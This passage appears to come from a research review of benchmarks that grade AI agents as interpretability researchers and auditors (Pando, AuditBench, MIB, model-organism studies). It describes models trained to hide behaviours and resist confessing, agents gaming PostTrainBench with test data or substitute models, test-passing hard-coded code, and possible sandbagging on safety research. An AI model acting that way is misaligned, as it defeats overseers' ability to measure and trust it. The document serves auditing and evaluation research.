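An agent working only from memory should do equally well at any α. Accuracy fell sharply once α passed 0.7, so the agent did use the evidence. Below 0.7, accuracy hardly changed, which could mean that the agent filled the gaps from memory or that the real pattern was still visible through the noise.

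MIB has the same weakness if the entrant is an AI agent. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small is published, so an agent could rank the edges partly from memory. Khan and colleagues left IOI out of their benchmark for this reason. MIB's private test set for IOI uses new names and objects, but the circuit is still the same, so using new networks with new circuits is better protection.

Published explanations can also be wrong. One attention head in Pythia-160M had the published label "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support the label. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary passages and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. A grader that used the label as the answer key would have marked the agent down for reasonably doubting it.

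They propose a check that needs no answer key. If an interpreter groups two heads as doing the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They measured the change for every pair of heads and calculated a silhouette score, which is higher when heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, random groups scored −0.28, the agent's groups averaged 0.03, and the experts' groups scored 0.21. The score tests only the grouping, so an interpreter that grouped the heads correctly but described every group wrongly would score as well as one that described them correctly.

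### Predicting what a model will do

Predictions are easier to grade than explanations because the evaluator can check them by running the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) measures whether interpretability tools help an AI agent predict a model's decisions. It also controls for the possibility that the agent could learn as much by asking the model to explain its decisions.

They trained 720 copies of the chat version of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten fields of information. Each copy follows its own hidden rule, a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. A third of the copies also learned to explain their rules truthfully. Another third learned to give a confident false explanation that cites only irrelevant fields, and the rest learned no explanation.

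The agent, GPT-5.1, sees ten inputs with the model's decisions and, in most conditions, one extra source of information about those inputs. It uses these to write a rule, which GPT-4.1 then applies to 90 new inputs. The score is the percentage of the model's decisions on the new inputs that GPT-4.1 predicts correctly.

| Extra information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
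| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE latents with descriptions | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Voting among decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked better than any tool. Otherwise, RelP, the slope-based method that also did well on MIB, gave the largest gain, at 4 to 5 points. SAE latents and circuit tracing gave no reliable gain. The 90% confidence intervals extend about 2 points either way, but every method was tested on the same models and examples, so the comparison between methods is more precise than those intervals would imply.

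The last row of the table is for a short program that uses no tools or language model. It finds decision trees consistent with the ten examples and takes a majority vote. It did better than GPT-5.1 with the same examples, and with false explanations it came within 0.2 points of RelP. The program has an advantage because it assumes the rule is a decision tree. Even so, the comparison suggests that the language model could have learned more from the examples, so some of RelP's gain may come from making up for that.

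Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here Y is the model's decision on a new input X, W is the tool's output, D is the set of examples and V is the model's explanation. I measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already has X, D and V. If I is 0.005 nats (a unit of information), even a perfect interpreter can gain at most √(0.005/2) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A small gain may therefore be due to the tool's output adding little information rather than to a poor interpreter.

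The poor results with SAEs do seem to come mostly from the tool rather than the interpreter. The researchers checked whether each tool's output distinguished fields in the rule from irrelevant ones. RelP and plain gradients did so with an AUC above 0.79, but the SAE scores were at about 0.50, which is chance, so a better interpreter would hardly have helped. An evaluator could use Pando to grade interpreters by supplying an informative tool, such as RelP, and replacing GPT-5.1 with each candidate in turn.

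### Finding a hidden behaviour

Pando's agents can't choose their own questions and know roughly what they are looking for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) sets a more open task. It uses versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

There are 56 models, four for each behaviour. Two of the four learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents that describe it. In each pair, one model was trained more strongly than the other not to confess.

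The investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can chat with the model it is investigating and, in most conditions, use one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it lists ten guesses, and the run succeeds if a language model judges that at least one describes the hidden behaviour. Each combination of model and tool gets 16 runs.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
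| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the start of a reply, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. For each, another language model writes many varied prompts, and the agent receives all the results. Without the generated prompts, the same three techniques scored 34.5% to 35.0%, slightly worse than ordinary chat. Tools that use the model's activations helped on the easiest group of models, where they averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On the models with the stronger training against confession, these tools lowered success by about 4 points.

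Sheshadri and colleagues call the main problem a tool-to-agent gap, in which tools that surface good evidence often don't help the agent reach the right conclusion. They give three reasons. First, agents neglect useful tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. Second, noisy tools mislead agents. Honesty steering, for example, made models admit to faults they didn't have. Third, agents fail to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE found latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents then asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

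In other cases an SAE clearly helped. For one model sceptical of AI regulation, an SAE raised the number of successful runs from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, but three other tools reached 14 or 15 in 16 on the same model.

This gap is a reason not to judge an interpreter by the quality of its tools. An SAE with excellent SAEBench scores may not help an agent that doesn't follow up on what it finds.

Allowing ten guesses makes it easier to succeed by chance. If each guess had an independent 5% chance of being right, the agent would succeed in 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, of runs. Real guesses aren't independent and the true chance is unknown, but an evaluator could measure how often guessing alone succeeds by having an agent list ten likely behaviours without talking to the model. Someone who has to act on an audit also needs to know which of the ten guesses to believe, and the success rate doesn't measure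 whether the agent can identify the right one.

### The training method changes the score

Researchers plant behaviours in models so that they know the right answer, but the way they plant a behaviour can make it unusually easy or hard to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* with 61 small models based on OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. (A "model organism" is a model that researchers train to misbehave in a particular way.) Each model had one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

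For each quirk, the researchers used seven training methods and adjusted them so that the models showed the quirk about equally often. Almost all the models had rates within 6 percentage points of the reference version's. A weak result therefore couldn't be explained simply by a model having barely learned its quirk.

They tested four techniques, including activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. The results differed greatly between training methods, and the ranking of those methods changed from one quirk to the next. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so the variation doesn't seem to be random. The most realistic training method, which mixed the quirk into the model's original training data, usually produced models that were among the hardest to interpret.

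The researchers trained another 96 models to imitate the outputs of models with a quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models but only 16.3% in their imitators. The rate was 5.6% for imitators of models trained on pairs of better and worse answers. All the imitators showed their quirks about as often as the models they imitated.

AuditBench varies its training methods too, and average success ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest. But Sheshadri and colleagues didn't match how strongly the models showed each behaviour, so part of that difference may be because some models showed their behaviour more visibly. All their models learned the behaviour in a separate step after ordinary training, which Szablewski and colleagues suspect makes the behaviour easier to find.

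An interpreter's success rate on planted behaviours therefore depends partly on how the behaviours were planted. Two interpreters tested on the same models can still be compared, though their order might change on models trained differently. It would be much riskier to read a 58% success rate as the chance of finding a behaviour that arose on its own. The evidence comes from models with about a billion parameters and from simple investigators that interpret results without planning further experiments. A more capable agent might be less sensitive to the training method.

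### Many attempts and withheld effort

An AI agent can also try far more variants than a person would. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code try to improve a Pando agent, and it tested 78 variants in about 25 hours at a cost of about $600. On the type of task used for development, the best variant predicted 82.7% of decisions, compared with 80.7% for RelP. Its lead shrank to 1.4 points on the other tasks and 0.8 points on models with false explanations. These differences are mostly within the margin of error, but one would expect the lead to shrink if some of the gain came from picking the luckiest of 78 attempts.

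Agents can also raise a score without doing the assigned task. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that the organisers of PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents train language models, had to re-audit their leaderboard. Some agents had built training data around the hidden test questions, and others had submitted a finished model in place of the one they were supposed to train. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), a coding agent searches for models that score well on interpretability tests. It is instructed to keep going without asking a human, and warned not to just write in the answers to the tests.

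The interpreter version of SCR would need similar safeguards. An agent with unlimited submissions could find a good selection without understanding any latent, by deleting latents one at a time and keeping every deletion that raised the score. The evaluator could prevent this by allowing one submission per probe and using a new pair of concepts for the final score.

An agent might also withhold effort on safety research, which interpretability often is, and its low score would then look like a lack of skill. Giving it the same task twice, described once as safety research and once as ordinary engineering, could help show whether it is withholding effort.

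### Acceptance test or first filter

The strongest reason to use task scores is that nobody has to believe the AI. An interpreter can write a persuasive account of a latent that it has misunderstood or wants to misrepresent, but being persuasive won't raise its accuracy on biographies it has never seen. Task scoring also takes so few resources that it can be applied to more findings than people could ever read.

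These benchmarks work best for grading an AI system when it delivers something to use rather than a claim. Suppose an agent removes gender bias from a classifier of biographies. If the classifier then does well on a large, balanced test set that the agent had no access to, the result supports using it on similar biographies, whatever the agent says about the latents it deleted, because the test scored the classifier itself.

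A benchmark average describes the interpreter's past work on other latents, so it does not establish that a particular statement such as "this latent tracks gender" is true. If 80% of the interpreter's labels are right and errors are independent, a list of 20 labels has only about a 1% chance (0.8²⁰) of containing no mistakes. The average also doesn't show which labels are wrong.

A finding can pass a task and still fit two different explanations. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a neuron that makes a translation model choose the masculine form, in training data where all the men are doctors and all the doctors are men. The neuron might detect doctors, which would be a bias, or men, which would not. Both explanations fit every example in that data, so no test on similar examples can decide between them. An evaluator needs sentences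 where only one of the two is present, such as one about a woman who is a doctor.

Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. For the gender latent, this means stating beforehand where it should and shouldn't be active, and what deleting it should do. The evaluator, not the interpreter, should then write the test cases. These should include other wordings and languages, since the "living room" latent worked well in English but failed in French.

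The interpreter's average is still useful here because it affects how likely a claim that passes a test is to be true. Suppose a test passes 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The table shows the results for 100 claims from a weak interpreter and 100 from a strong one.

| | Weak interpreter | Strong interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| True claims out of 100 | 10 | 80 |
| True claims that pass | 9 | 72 |
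| False claims that pass | 18 | 4 |
| Share of passing claims that are true | 33% | 95% |

Among claims that pass the same test, the weak interpreter has two false claims for every true one, while the strong interpreter has one false claim for every 18 true ones. Requiring claims to pass a second test with independent errors would raise the true share of the weak interpreter's passing claims from 33% to 69%. A second test that shared a flaw with the first, such as using the same English biographies, would add much less.

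It therefore makes sense to use task scores as a first filter on interpreters, and to test separately each finding that someone intends to act on. The filter is less reliable when the benchmark differs from the real work. Gemini's descriptions scored 0.59 out of 1 on Khan and colleagues' small networks, but 0.20 on the ten components of Llama, with partly correct descriptions counted as half. Someone who used the first score to decide how strictly to check Gemini's claims about Llama would have checked too little.
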